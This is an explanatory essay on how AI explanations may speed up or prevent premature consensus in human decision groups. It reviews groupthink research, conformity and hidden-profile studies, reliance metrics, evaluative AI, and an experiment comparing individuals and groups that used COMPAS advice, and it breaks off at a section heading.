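# Groupthink in human-AI teams: how AI explanations reinforce or counter premature consensus

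## Groupthink, premature consensus and AI explanations

The psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for what happens when a group's striving for agreement overrides its realistic appraisal of the alternatives. He developed the idea by studying governments and their advisers, long before they could consult AI systems. It is relevant to human-AI teams because a hiring panel, hospital team or credit committee may now start its discussion from an AI recommendation, which is a decision or prediction that an AI system offers. The system often also shows an explanation, which is anything that supports or clarifies the recommendation, such as the factors that weighed most, a written rationale or a statement of confidence.

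An AI explanation might lead a group to agree too soon by giving its members a ready argument for advice that nobody has tested, or it might prevent this by exposing a weakness in the advice that a doubter can point to. Two fields have done research relevant to which of these happens, mostly separately. Social psychologists have studied how groups reach agreement too soon, and computer scientists have studied how people use AI advice. However, much of the computer science research on explanations concerns individuals, as Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) point out in *Better Together*.

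### Janis's theory

Janis wondered how able advisers could have approved a plan as poor as the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, he found an answer during a seminar on small groups. He suggested that the White House advisers had behaved like the ordinary citizens in his research, who sought agreement when they felt strong solidarity. He first published the theory in 1971 and expanded it in later books.

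*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the full groupthink model as a causal chain. It starts with cohesion, the members' attachment to one another and to the group, which Janis thought necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Faults in how the group is organised make groupthink more likely: isolation from outsiders, a leader who takes sides, a lack of methodical procedures, and members of similar background and ideology. A stressful situation, in which the group faces a threat, sees little hope of a better solution than the leader's, and has lost confidence through recent failures or a moral dilemma, also makes it more likely. These conditions produce a drive for agreement, which in turn produces visible symptoms. The symptoms accompany a faulty decision process that makes success unlikely.

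*Groupthink*, the essay in which Janis introduced the theory, lists eight symptoms. Group members share an illusion that they are invulnerable, explain away warnings, take the group's morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They put pressure on anyone who voices doubt, censor their own misgivings and read silence as assent, which creates an illusion of unanimity. Some act as self-appointed "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the leader and other members.

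Several of these appeared in the Bay of Pigs meetings. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, wrote a memorandum with strong objections but raised only a few timid questions in the meetings. Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately instead of asking whether anyone else shared it. He did not call on Schlesinger at the decisive vote. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him not to push the matter further.

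A group in this state makes decisions with observable flaws. It considers few options, often only two. It does not reconsider its preferred option when new risks emerge, and it spends little time on whether rejected options could be made to work. Members seek little expert advice, focus on facts that support the chosen policy, and make no plans for setbacks.

Janis proposed nine remedies, drawn largely from two successes: the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Kennedy handled with nearly the same advisers. The leader should ask every member to act as a critic and should not state a preference at the start. Separate groups should work on the same question, the main group should split up from time to time, and members should discuss the group's thinking with trusted colleagues outside it. Outside experts should challenge the core members, and at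 least one member should play devil's advocate, arguing against the majority view. If a rival is involved, the group should set aside time to consider the rival's warning signals. After reaching a preliminary agreement, it should hold a "second-chance" meeting where members can raise remaining doubts. Janis admitted that open criticism could prolong debate in an emergency and leave people angry, and Yale Alumni Magazine notes that he called the remedies hypothetical.

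### How the theory has fared

Groupthink theory became famous much faster than researchers tested it. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of it, roughly one a year.

One obvious weakness of the historical evidence is that Janis chose his cases, four fiascos and two successes, knowing how they had ended. Anyone who looks for suppressed doubts behind a known disaster will probably find some. This problem is hard to escape even with a more careful method, such as the one used in a study of the 1986 Challenger launch. James Esser and a co-author coded 88 statements from the official inquiry into the accident and found twice as many for groupthink as against it, with the ratio rising in the last day before launch. But they had no comparison group, and Aldag and Fuller objected that the late rise could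 be the ordinary convergence of any group approaching a decision.

The most rigorous case study came from Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 1992. They used a standard set of statements to describe the group dynamics behind ten decisions, then compared each profile with ideal types of groupthink and vigilant decision making. Esser (1998) reports in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* that the comparison supported Janis's classification of his cases. It also weakened his explanation of them, because organisational faults predicted the drive for agreement but cohesion and a stressful situation did not.

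Laboratory experiments have produced similar results. In 1977, Matie Flowers trained leaders either to be open or to press for their own solution, and had them lead teams of students working on a school personnel problem. Some teams were acquaintances and others were strangers. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and raised more facts, while whether the members knew each other made no difference. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found fairly consistent evidence that directive leaders do harm, some evidence that procedure matters, and little evidence that cohesion contributes to groupthink. Several experiments even found less self-censorship in cohesive groups.

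Bad decisions, the outcome that made the theory important, have been even harder to produce in experiments. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues produced them by giving groups a shared label and threatening their self-esteem with the prospect that a video of a poor performance would be used in training classes. Groups with both the label and the threat made bad decisions, but so did groups with neither, which is a problem for the theory. In a broader test in 2000, Won-Woo Park examined 23 of the model's predictions. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, notes that only two were supported, while seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction.

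Researchers disagree about which parts of Janis's theory to keep. Turner and Pratkanis found no published evidence for the strict reading, in which groupthink requires all of Janis's conditions, or for the additive reading, in which each further condition makes it worse. They thought the results better fitted a looser reading, in which the outcome depends on the particular mix of conditions. Others have rebuilt the theory around a group's wish to protect its shared identity, its excessive confidence in its own abilities, or collective optimism. Aldag and Fuller proposed replacing it with a general model of group problem solving that covers more than fiascos.

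The modest claim that groups can value agreement too highly has held up better than the rest of groupthink theory. Aldag, one of the theory's harshest critics, does not object to using the word "groupthink" for this tendency alone. He adds that psychologists knew of the danger before Janis, and that evidence for it does not confirm the whole model.

Premature consensus is a better name for this narrower idea. It is agreement that a group reaches before it has examined the alternatives, the doubts and the information its members hold. The definition doesn't require a crisis, a close-knit group or a belief in the group's own morality, so it can apply to strangers who meet for an hour in a laboratory. It is also easier to test, because a researcher can record what a group discussed before it agreed. Janis, by contrast, wanted to see "practically all the symptoms" together with their causes and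 consequences.

### Two reasons to go along

People may go along with others because they take the others' agreement as evidence, which is called informational conformity. In an example from Collins's *Group decision making*, if Jane has good judgement and backs a project, her support is a reason to think better of it. People may also go along to avoid the social consequences of disagreeing, which is called normative conformity. Someone who thinks Jane is wrong may still keep quiet to protect their reputation or avoid an argument.

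The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on conformity in the 1950s. A participant joined a group for what looked like an eyesight test and had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. The other members were actors who gave the same wrong answer aloud on most rounds, and the participant answered last or nearly last. People almost never made a mistake when alone, but they gave the wrong answer on about a third of the rounds in which the actors did. Bain's *How group dynamics affect decisions* reports that almost 75% of people agreed with the group, a figure that counts anyone who did so at least once.

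Asch then gave the participant an ally, one person in the group who answered correctly, and conformity fell to about a quarter of its former level. It rose again when the ally joined the majority partway through. Conformity also fell when a dissenter chose a different wrong line, so breaking the unanimity helped even when no one else gave the right answer.

Some of those who yielded told Asch afterwards that they had come to think the majority was right. Others had known the answer but did not want to stand out. A private ballot helps to distinguish these motives. If the pressure is purely normative, a member's public answer changes but the private one does not. If the member has taken the others' view as evidence, both change. Janis thought of groupthink mainly as sincere acceptance of the group's view. According to Esser's summary, Clark McCauley later reanalysed Janis's cases and found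 that the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions also involved public agreement without private belief.

These experiments tested one real participant at a time, allowed no discussion, and used questions whose right answer anyone could see. A loan committee has no script and no obvious right answer, and its members usually have better reasons to defer to one another.

### What the members know separately

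A group can also agree too soon without any pressure to conform, because its members discuss the wrong things. Researchers study this with a hidden profile, a task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling information that each holds alone.

Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates. Candidate X has three strengths and candidate Y has six, all equally important. Each person knows all three of X's strengths but only two of Y's.

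| Who | Strengths of X they know | Strengths of Y they know | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X1, X2, X3 | Y1, Y2 | X, by 3 to 2 |
| Ben | X1, X2, X3 | Y3, Y4 | X, by 3 to 2 |
| Chloe | X1, X2, X3 | Y5, Y6 | X, by 3 to 2 |
| All three together | X1, X2, X3 | Y1 to Y6 | Y, by 6 to 3 |

If they vote immediately, X wins unanimously, and no one has any doubts to suppress. They find the better choice only if they keep talking after discovering that they agree, which is when most groups would stop.

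In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) used a task of this kind, a simulated political caucus. Members read partial descriptions of the candidates, which the experimenters had slanted against the best one, and then met to discuss them. Together, the members had enough information to correct the slant, but the groups still tended to choose the candidate most members had favoured at the outset. Stasser and Titus proposed that this happens through biased sampling, in which discussion favours facts that everyone already knows and facts that support members' existing preferences. A fact that three members know is more likely to come up than one that a single member knows, because any of the three can mention it.

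Memory adds to the problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list overload among the causes, along with a tendency to recall facts that favour one's first choice. People may also hold back what they do remember. Collins cites a study of more than 500 mock jury trials in which the experimenters never saw anyone volunteer information against their own preferred outcome.

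### What an AI explanation can look like

"Explanation" covers displays that have little in common. Imagine a credit committee whose AI system recommends refusing a loan. The members might see any of the following:

- Feature importance: "Missed payments raised the estimated risk most; nine years in the same job lowered it."
- A narrative explanation: "The applicant has missed three payments and carries heavy debt, so a new loan would probably end in default."
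- A confidence statement: "Refuse. Estimated chance that this recommendation is right: 72%."
- A for-and-against explanation: "For refusing: three missed payments. For lending: nine years in the same job and falling debt."

Feature importance usually comes from a separate calculation. LIME, one common method, makes many small changes to the case, records how the system's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP, another, divides the difference between this prediction and the average one among the features. It credits each feature with its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. Schmude and colleagues regard both as tools for experts that do not meet the needs of people without technical training.

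The four formats give a committee different things to discuss. A narrative is the easiest to repeat in a meeting and usually supports one side. A confidence statement indicates how much doubt is warranted, but not what the members should doubt. The for-and-against format at least presents the opposing case, so no member has to take the social risk of raising it first.

Any of these may be unsound. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point to cases where the recommendation is right but the explanation is wrong, or the reverse. So a committee that finds a mistake in the explanation has not yet shown that the recommendation is wrong.

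### Measuring reliance

Experiments on AI advice usually ask whether people followed it when they should have. Three fractions capture this:

- Over-reliance = wrong recommendations that people followed ÷ all wrong recommendations.
- Under-reliance = right recommendations that people rejected ÷ all right recommendations.
- Appropriate reliance = (right recommendations followed + wrong recommendations overruled) ÷ all recommendations.

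Suppose the credit committee makes ten yes-or-no decisions and the AI is right on seven. For each one, the committee records a first judgement, sees the AI's recommendation, and then decides.

| AI recommendation | Committee's first judgement | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
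| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The AI was wrong three times and the committee followed it in two of those cases, so over-reliance is 2/3, or 67%. The committee rejected one of the AI's seven right recommendations, which makes under-reliance 1/7, or 14%. It followed the other six and overruled one wrong recommendation, so appropriate reliance is 7/10, or 70%.

The last figure can be misleading on its own. A committee that approved all ten recommendations without reading them would also score 70%, with over-reliance of 100% and under-reliance of zero. Studies that report only final accuracy or overall agreement with the AI have the same problem.

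In the table's last row, the committee had already made the same mistake as the AI before it saw the recommendation. The standard measure counts this as over-reliance, although the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis describe a newer approach that considers only cases where the first judgement and the advice conflict. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgements that people correct when the AI is right, here 2/3. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first judgements that they keep when the AI is wrong, here 1/2. Both measures require people to commit to a judgement before they see the advice.

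### Signs of premature consensus

Even a full set of reliance figures doesn't show how the group reached its decision. A committee that accepts a correct recommendation within seconds, without discussion, has relied on the AI appropriately but has also agreed prematurely. If another committee argues for an hour, hears every doubt and still follows a wrong recommendation, it has over-relied on the AI but shown little sign of groupthink.

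Direct signs of premature consensus come from the discussion and from what members say in private. The simplest measure is the time to first agreement, though a quick agreement may just mean an easy case. The number of alternatives discussed and the number of unshared facts mentioned are better indicators. Researchers can count unshared facts exactly in a hidden-profile task because they decide which facts each member receives. A gap between members' private views and their public vote can reveal agreement that they do not believe in.

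Groupthink researchers have used measures similar to all four for decades. They have counted proposed solutions and facts, timed decisions and asked members privately what they thought. Private answers can show less agreement than a vote suggests. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, which Esser describes, groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and adopted the leader's solution, yet their members agreed with it less in private.

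Most studies of AI advice measure only reliance. For their review, Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Of these, 16 reported decision accuracy, 13 over-reliance and eight under-reliance, and 20 used participants without relevant expertise. The objective measures in the review compare people's decisions with the AI's advice or with the correct answer, so researchers can calculate all of them without knowing whether participants said anything.

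## Three views of what an AI explanation does to a group

Imagine that a foundation has asked a panel of three to decide on a grant application. The applicants want to test a cheap sensor that finds leaks in village water pipes. Nadia chairs the panel, Omar is an engineer and Ruth is an accountant. The foundation's AI system recommends rejection and shows this narrative explanation:

> Earlier trials of similar sensors failed, the budget depends on a supplier who has not signed a contract, and the team has never run a project of this size. The project is therefore unlikely to succeed.

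All three reasons are accurate. But Omar knows that the earlier sensors failed because their batteries ran out, and the new ones don't need batteries. Ruth knows that this supplier never signs before a grant comes through and has always delivered. Neither has told the others. The panel might still be right to reject the application, but it can't judge the application properly until it has heard both facts.

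Researchers disagree about how the AI's explanation affects a panel like this. Some think explanations speed up agreement, others think only one-sided explanations do, and others think the panel's procedure matters more than anything shown on the screen. Some hold parts of more than one view.

### Explanations hasten agreement

For most decisions the evidence is never complete, so people need some way to tell when they have thought enough. The philosopher Nguyen (2021) argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that they use the feeling of clarity, and keep thinking about a matter until it seems clear. This is sensible for people with limited time, but a matter can seem clear to people who don't understand it. People who understand something can easily explain it and pass it on, so an account that makes explaining easy can make people feel that they understand.

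The AI's rationale makes explaining very easy. A minute after reading it, Nadia could tell the foundation's trustees why the project will fail, although she has learned almost nothing about sensors. Nguyen offers the idea as a plausible hypothesis about individuals. He had other cases in mind, mainly conspiracy theories and bureaucratic metrics. Applying it to a panel requires a further argument about what happens when several people read the same rationale.

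Agreement among three people is normally good evidence because each of them could have noticed a different problem. Suppose each panel member, working alone, would be right on 70% of yes-or-no decisions, and their mistakes are independent. All three would be right 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and all three would be wrong 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so a unanimous panel would be right in about 93% of cases. Now suppose all three adopt the rationale of an AI that is right 70% of the time. They will always be unanimous but right in only 70% of cases. Members who don't know where their colleagues' opinions came from may mistake this shared reliance on the AI for independent agreement.

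The rationale also makes it harder to disagree. If the screen showed only "Reject", Omar could say that he liked the project and ask the others what they thought. With three specific reasons in front of everyone, he seems to need an answer to each, but he has only one. His colleagues may take his doubt as a sign that he hasn't read the material. The members can also feel that they have deliberated, because they go through the reasons, agree with each and record them in the minutes, even though every reason came from the AI.

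De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, make a similar argument about panels that screen new ideas. They warn that confident rationales give evaluators "ready-made justifications" for dismissing the ideas that most need consideration. Evaluators may read the rationale instead of the submission it should help them check. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, suggest that evaluators use a narrative's coherence as a shortcut to a decision.

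Another danger develops more slowly. Panels that work together for years form unspoken criteria for what counts as promising, and an AI system trained on their past decisions will learn them. De Freitas and colleagues point out that a new member or a dissenter could once have disrupted such habits, but that they are harder to notice in a system whose output looks like a principled judgement. If the foundation trained its AI on old rejections, the remark about the team's inexperience may only reflect the panel's long-standing preference for established teams. Nadia would then mistake the AI's agreement with her for independent support.

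De Freitas and colleagues favour withholding rationales altogether when panels screen ideas, though they want more research on whether some form of explanation would be safe. They also suggest having the AI write the strongest possible case for each idea before anyone scores it.

Without the rationale, however, Omar would not know that the AI had counted the earlier trials against the project, and he might never think to mention the batteries. Anyone who defends a ban on rationales has to believe that panels mostly repeat them instead of challenging them.

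### One-sided explanations are the problem

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise, but hardly ever gives an opinion. Miller thinks almost all explainable AI resembles Bluster in being "recommendation-driven", an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend".

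Miller mainly objects that a single recommendation encourages fixation, in which people look for evidence about one hypothesis and neglect the others. He thinks both over-reliance and under-reliance often result from fixation, since people can fixate on the machine's answer or on their own. The usual explanations do little to prevent this. A contrastive explanation, for example, gives the panel the reasons the AI recommends rejection over funding, but doesn't include any reasons why funding might be right.

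He also argues that such explanations direct people to the wrong problem. His account of good decision making starts from abductive reasoning, in which someone notices an event that needs explaining, forms hypotheses, judges how likely each is by looking for evidence for and against it, settles on one for now, and revises it if new evidence appears. A doctor with an AI adviser has to do this twice, once to work out what is causing the patient's symptoms and again to work out why the AI gave its diagnosis. Conventional explanations help mainly with the second task. On the grant panel, the explanations help Nadia, Omar and Ruth understand why the AI rejected the project, but they need to know whether the project would work.

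Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", provides evidence for and against whichever option the user wants to examine, including comparisons between any two. It may first narrow the options to a manageable set, but it doesn't necessarily recommend one. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions starts with seven possible conditions and highlights three likely ones. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine the other two in the same way.

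For the grant panel, such a tool might show something like this:

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Fund in full | The sensors are cheap, and the villages lose a lot of water to leaks | Earlier trials failed; the team has never run a project of this size |
| Fund a small pilot | The team has run projects of this size; results would come within a year | The supplier has not signed a contract |
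| Reject | Earlier trials failed | The earlier sensors had a different design |

The display includes an option that the original recommendation left out. It also includes a point in the project's favour that raises the question of how the earlier sensors differed.

Miller distinguishes evaluative AI from the simpler idea of making people wait or think before they see the AI's answer. He compares the delay to Bluster pausing before giving an opinion, because the explanation still covers only the machine's preferred option. With evaluative AI, users decide which options to investigate, and Miller thinks this control will make them more willing to engage with the evidence.

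He admits that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting one. Only three of the more than 100 people he asked during a talk preferred Bluster, but he expects that people using real systems will often choose the option that takes less work. He therefore recommends evaluative AI for decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. A grant panel with ten applications fits that description better than one with two thousand. Le, Miller and colleagues have since tested a version of the idea with individual decision makers in *Towards the New XAI* (2024).

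Miller's argument concerns one decision maker. In a group, the for-and-against format also spares a doubter like Omar from having to raise the opposing case first. Visible uncertainty might help him in a similar way. If the AI gives its recommendation a 60% chance of being right, it also gives it a 40% chance of being wrong, and a member who shares that doubt can hardly seem unreasonable. *XAI for Group-AI Interaction* (Naiseh, Webb and colleagues, 2024) suggests highlighting uncertainty as one way to counter groupthink.

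The nearest support for this in advice about human groups comes from Sunstein and Hastie (2015). In *How to defeat groupthink*, they recommend that leaders refuse to state a firm view at the outset, because this "creates space" for others to speak. The analogy is imperfect because an AI, unlike Nadia, can't make life difficult for a colleague who disagrees with it. Any social pressure has to come from members who have accepted its advice. A confidence figure could also backfire, since a 95% estimate might silence Omar completely. Miller himself notes that showing a probability for each option may lead people to fixate on the most likely one.

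The evaluative approach has two further weaknesses in a group. Miller wants the decision maker to control which options the tool examines, but a panel has several decision makers, who may share one keyboard. If Nadia operates the tool and asks only about the case for rejection, Prudence's output becomes as one-sided as Bluster's. Also, even a balanced table contains only the information available to the AI, so it leaves out what Ruth knows about the supplier. Because all the members read the table, its contents become shared information, which Stasser and Titus expected to dominate discussion.

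### Procedure matters more than content

Suppose the panel has Miller's balanced table, and Nadia opens the meeting by saying it looks like a rejection to her. Ruth respects Nadia's judgement and agrees. Omar, now outnumbered, decides the batteries aren't worth an argument. *Four Failures of Deliberating Groups* describes this as a cascade, in which later speakers follow earlier ones and don't disclose what they know. Either informational or normative conformity can produce one. If Omar had spoken first, the panel might have funded the project on the basis of the same table.

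Those who emphasise procedure conclude that researchers have paid too much attention to the screen. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, observe that most studies comparing ways of working with AI vary the system's output, including its explanations, while fewer vary the process by which people and AI reach a decision. They call the rules for that process a collaboration protocol and distinguish five main kinds:

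- Foreclosure: people decide without AI.
- Traditional support: people see the AI's advice along with the case.
- Inhibition: the designers put an obstacle between people and the advice. In the simplest version, people must record a decision before they see it.
- Displacement: the AI affects the process, but people don't deal with it directly.
- Replacement: the AI decides alone.

Displacement is the least familiar of the three. In the version that Cabitza and colleagues used, one person assesses the case without seeing the AI's opinion. If the AI disagrees, the case goes to a second person, who has no contact with the first, and the majority decides. On the grant panel, Omar might assess the application alone and favour funding it. If the AI disagreed, the application would go to Ruth, whose vote would decide. Neither would read a rationale from the AI, so neither could repeat one. But they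 would not talk to each other either, so Ruth would never hear about the batteries.

Most proposals keep the discussion and change what comes before it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that an accountant record a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100% before the system reveals the AI's output. If the grant panel had done the same, Omar would have written down his point about batteries before he had any reason to suppress it. The proposal leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or make people cling to a mistaken first answer.

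Other proposals concern how the meeting is run. Sunstein and Hastie would have Nadia speak late and tell the panel beforehand that Omar knows about engineering and Ruth about finance, so that everyone expects each of them to contribute something different. They have doubts about appointing a devil's advocate, whom colleagues can discount as insincere, and prefer a "red team" that builds the strongest case against a plan. Here, someone would prepare the case against rejection, whatever the AI has shown. Janis's own remedies, such as impartial leaders and second-chance meetings, were also almost entirely procedural.

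Even De Freitas and colleagues, who want to withhold rationales, propose a procedure for group idea generation. People would first work with the AI privately and submit their ideas to an anonymous pool before the group begins its discussion. They add that this only postpones the problem if senior people then dominate the discussion.

Procedure and content are hard to separate completely. Cabitza and colleagues class Miller's evaluative AI as a form of inhibition because it withholds advice. The tool therefore changes two things, since it shows evidence on both sides and makes people reach a judgement without a recommendation. If a panel did better with it than with an ordinary AI recommendation, either change could be the reason.

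Procedure can also only bring out objections that members already have. If Omar missed the meeting, no speaking order would lead Nadia and Ruth to think of the batteries. An explanation that mentioned the different design of the earlier sensors might at least prompt them to ask.

### From one user to several

Naiseh and colleagues give four reasons why findings about single users may not carry over to groups. They draw on earlier research and report no experiment of their own, so their paper offers possible differences rather than evidence that groups do differ.

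One reason is that group dynamics are complex. Members differ in expertise, influence, familiarity with AI and attitudes towards it. Naiseh and colleagues conclude that a system may need to offer explanations in several formats. Doing so could have side effects that a study of single users would miss. If only Omar understands a chart of feature importance, the others must rely on his reading of it, and he gains influence over the decision. Giving each member a different explanation would at least keep them from all starting from the same argument, but they might then talk past one another.

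Groups may also amplify biases. Naiseh and colleagues name groupthink and also equality bias, the tendency to give everyone's opinion equal weight regardless of competence. Experts contribute to equality bias by playing down what they know. On an engineering question, Omar's opinion should count for more than Nadia's, but the panel may treat it as one vote in three. Naiseh and colleagues worry that AI advice will make this worse by encouraging specialists to defer to the system even when they have valid concerns. They suggest explanations that draw attention to members' expertise. For instance, the grant system might flag the failed trials as a question for the panel's engineer.

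An AI's explanation can also affect how much panel members trust one another. Someone working alone with an AI only has to decide how much to trust the AI. On a panel, an explanation that contradicts one member in front of the others can cause tension or damage that member's standing, particularly if colleagues regard the AI as more objective than a person. If Omar had praised the application before the AI's reasons appeared, Ruth might trust him less on the next one, even though he was right about the batteries. Researchers would not see this effect in an experiment that ended after a single decision.

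Lastly, researchers have to evaluate explanations differently for groups. For one user, they can ask whether the explanation was clear, relevant and satisfying. For a group, Naiseh and colleagues want them to examine how the explanation passes between members, how it affects cohesion and communication, and how members resolve conflicts. They propose mapping how information flows through the group and following groups over time. They also list consensus-building as something to evaluate. This criterion needs care, because the narrative about the failed trials might score very well for helping the panel to agree, and someone worried about premature consensus would object to it for the same reason.

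None of this shows that groups do worse than individuals given the same explanation. Naiseh and colleagues themselves expect groups to benefit from combining different kinds of expertise, and a panel of three has more chances to notice a mistake than a single reader.

### Where the predictions differ

To test these views, researchers could give many panels the same applications, with known outcomes and some wrong AI recommendations, and vary one thing at a time. The views lead to different answers to the following questions:

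- Do panels take longer to agree, and mention more facts of their own, when they see the recommendation without a rationale? They should if explanations hasten agreement. Miller's argument implies less improvement, because the panel still has a single recommendation to fixate on.
- Does a for-and-against explanation reduce over-reliance compared with a one-sided one of the same length and fluency? Miller's argument implies that it does. If clarity itself ends discussion, a neat summary of both sides could end it just as quickly.
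- Are members who privately disagree more likely to say so when the AI shows low confidence? They should be if uncertainty licenses doubt. If procedure matters more, the answer will depend mainly on whether the chair has already spoken.
- Does an objection from an AI work as well as one from a colleague? It should if panels lack only the opposing arguments. It may not if they need a person who is willing to press the point.
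- Do members mention facts that are not on the screen? Balanced evidence might prompt them to. Those who emphasise procedure would expect them to do so mainly when someone asks each of them directly.
- Do panels examine an explanation more critically if the members have recorded their own judgements first? This is the clearest prediction of the procedural view, and the danger is that members will defend what they wrote instead.
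- Does the same explanation change a panel's decisions as much as it changes an individual's? If it does, researchers can apply the many studies of single users to groups with more confidence.

Evaluative AI changes content and procedure together, so a useful experiment would vary them separately while showing every panel the same recommendation. Half the panels would see a one-sided rationale and half a for-and-against explanation. Within each group, half the panels would record their judgements before seeing anything from the AI. If one-sidedness is the main problem, panels with the for-and-against explanation should over-rely less under both procedures. If procedure matters more, recording judgements first should make the larger difference, whichever explanation the panel sees. Adding panels that see no explanation would test whether even the for-and-against explanation is better than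 none.

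## Do groups scrutinise AI advice less than individuals do?

A group has more chances than one person to notice that an AI recommendation is wrong, but each member may leave the checking to someone else. A group that can't agree can also use AI advice to settle the argument, which someone deciding alone has no need to do.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared individuals and small groups who received the same AI advice. The AI gave only predictions, so this early experiment provides a baseline for how groups use advice without explanations.

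### The same advice for individuals and groups

Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, they saw a profile with eight details, such as age, race, earlier crimes and the current charge. They also saw a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several American states have used to assess this risk. The profiles came from real cases in Broward County, Florida, so the researchers knew who had reoffended.

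Chiang and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants first practised on eight defendants and found out after each one whether they had been right. COMPAS was right on five of the eight. They then judged six more defendants without feedback, either alone or in a group. Group members discussed each case in a text chat, using animal avatars instead of names, and couldn't move on until everyone chose the same answer. Participants earned 40 cents for each correct prediction. The researchers planned groups of three, but some people dropped out, so the final data covered 93 individuals, 49 groups of three and 43 pairs.

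| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's | 60% | 73% |
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The three differences in reliance were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not.

Some of these matches must be coincidence. When people in a pilot study judged the same defendants without any advice, 42.3% of their predictions agreed with COMPAS. Nobody in the main experiment recorded a judgement before seeing the advice, so it is impossible to tell which decisions the AI changed. But coincidence can't easily explain the gap between individuals and groups, because both came from the same pool of participants and judged the same kind of cases.

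Groups' extra reliance on COMPAS did not make them less accurate on average. Compared with individuals, groups were 13 percentage points more accurate on the cases COMPAS got right and 15 points less accurate on the cases it got wrong. COMPAS was right for 56.7% of the defendants in the main experiment, so the two effects almost cancelled out. Someone who copied every recommendation would have done about as well as either the individuals or the groups, and better than people in the pilot study, who were right only 47.5% of the time.

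### How accuracy can stand still while scrutiny falls

The same cancelling can happen with a better AI and more able people. Suppose a three-person committee decides yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Each member is right 65% of the time, and the AI is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a case that misleads one member is no more likely to mislead another or the AI.

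Without the AI, the committee is right when all three members are right or exactly two are:

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.718

Now let each member follow the AI without checking in a random half of cases, and use their own judgement in the other half. When the AI is right, a member is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825. When the AI is wrong, a member is right only by ignoring it and judging correctly, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325. Putting these numbers into the same majority formula gives the following results:

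| | Committee without AI | Committee whose members follow the AI half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI is right | 71.8% | 91.9% |
| Right when the AI is wrong | 71.8% | 24.8% |
| Right overall | 71.8% | 71.8% |

Over 1,000 decisions, the committee gains about 140 correct answers where the AI is right and loses about 141 where it is wrong. Overall accuracy barely changes, so it does not show the AI's effect. The committee now catches a quarter of the AI's errors, whereas its members could have avoided almost three-quarters of them by ignoring the AI.

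The near-perfect match in overall accuracy depends on these particular numbers. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the committee's accuracy would rise to 78.5%, and if it were right 60% of the time, accuracy would fall to 65.1%. The committee would catch only a quarter of the AI's errors in both cases, so a loss of scrutiny can be even harder to detect from overall accuracy when the AI is good than when it is mediocre.

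The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. People and AI systems often read the same file, and the same misleading detail can fool them all. A committee working from the same file as the AI would miss many of the AI's errors even if nobody deferred to it.

The calculation also shows that a group can over-rely on AI more than its members do, even without social pressure. One person who followed the AI half the time would be right in 32.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 24.8% for the committee. A majority vote amplifies whichever answer most members lean towards, which in these cases is the wrong one.

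This effect is too small to explain what Chiang and colleagues found. If three people each followed wrong advice 53% of the time, as the individuals did, and then voted independently, the majority would follow it about 54% of the time. The real groups followed it 68% of the time, so something else probably happened while they talked.

### How the advice entered the discussion

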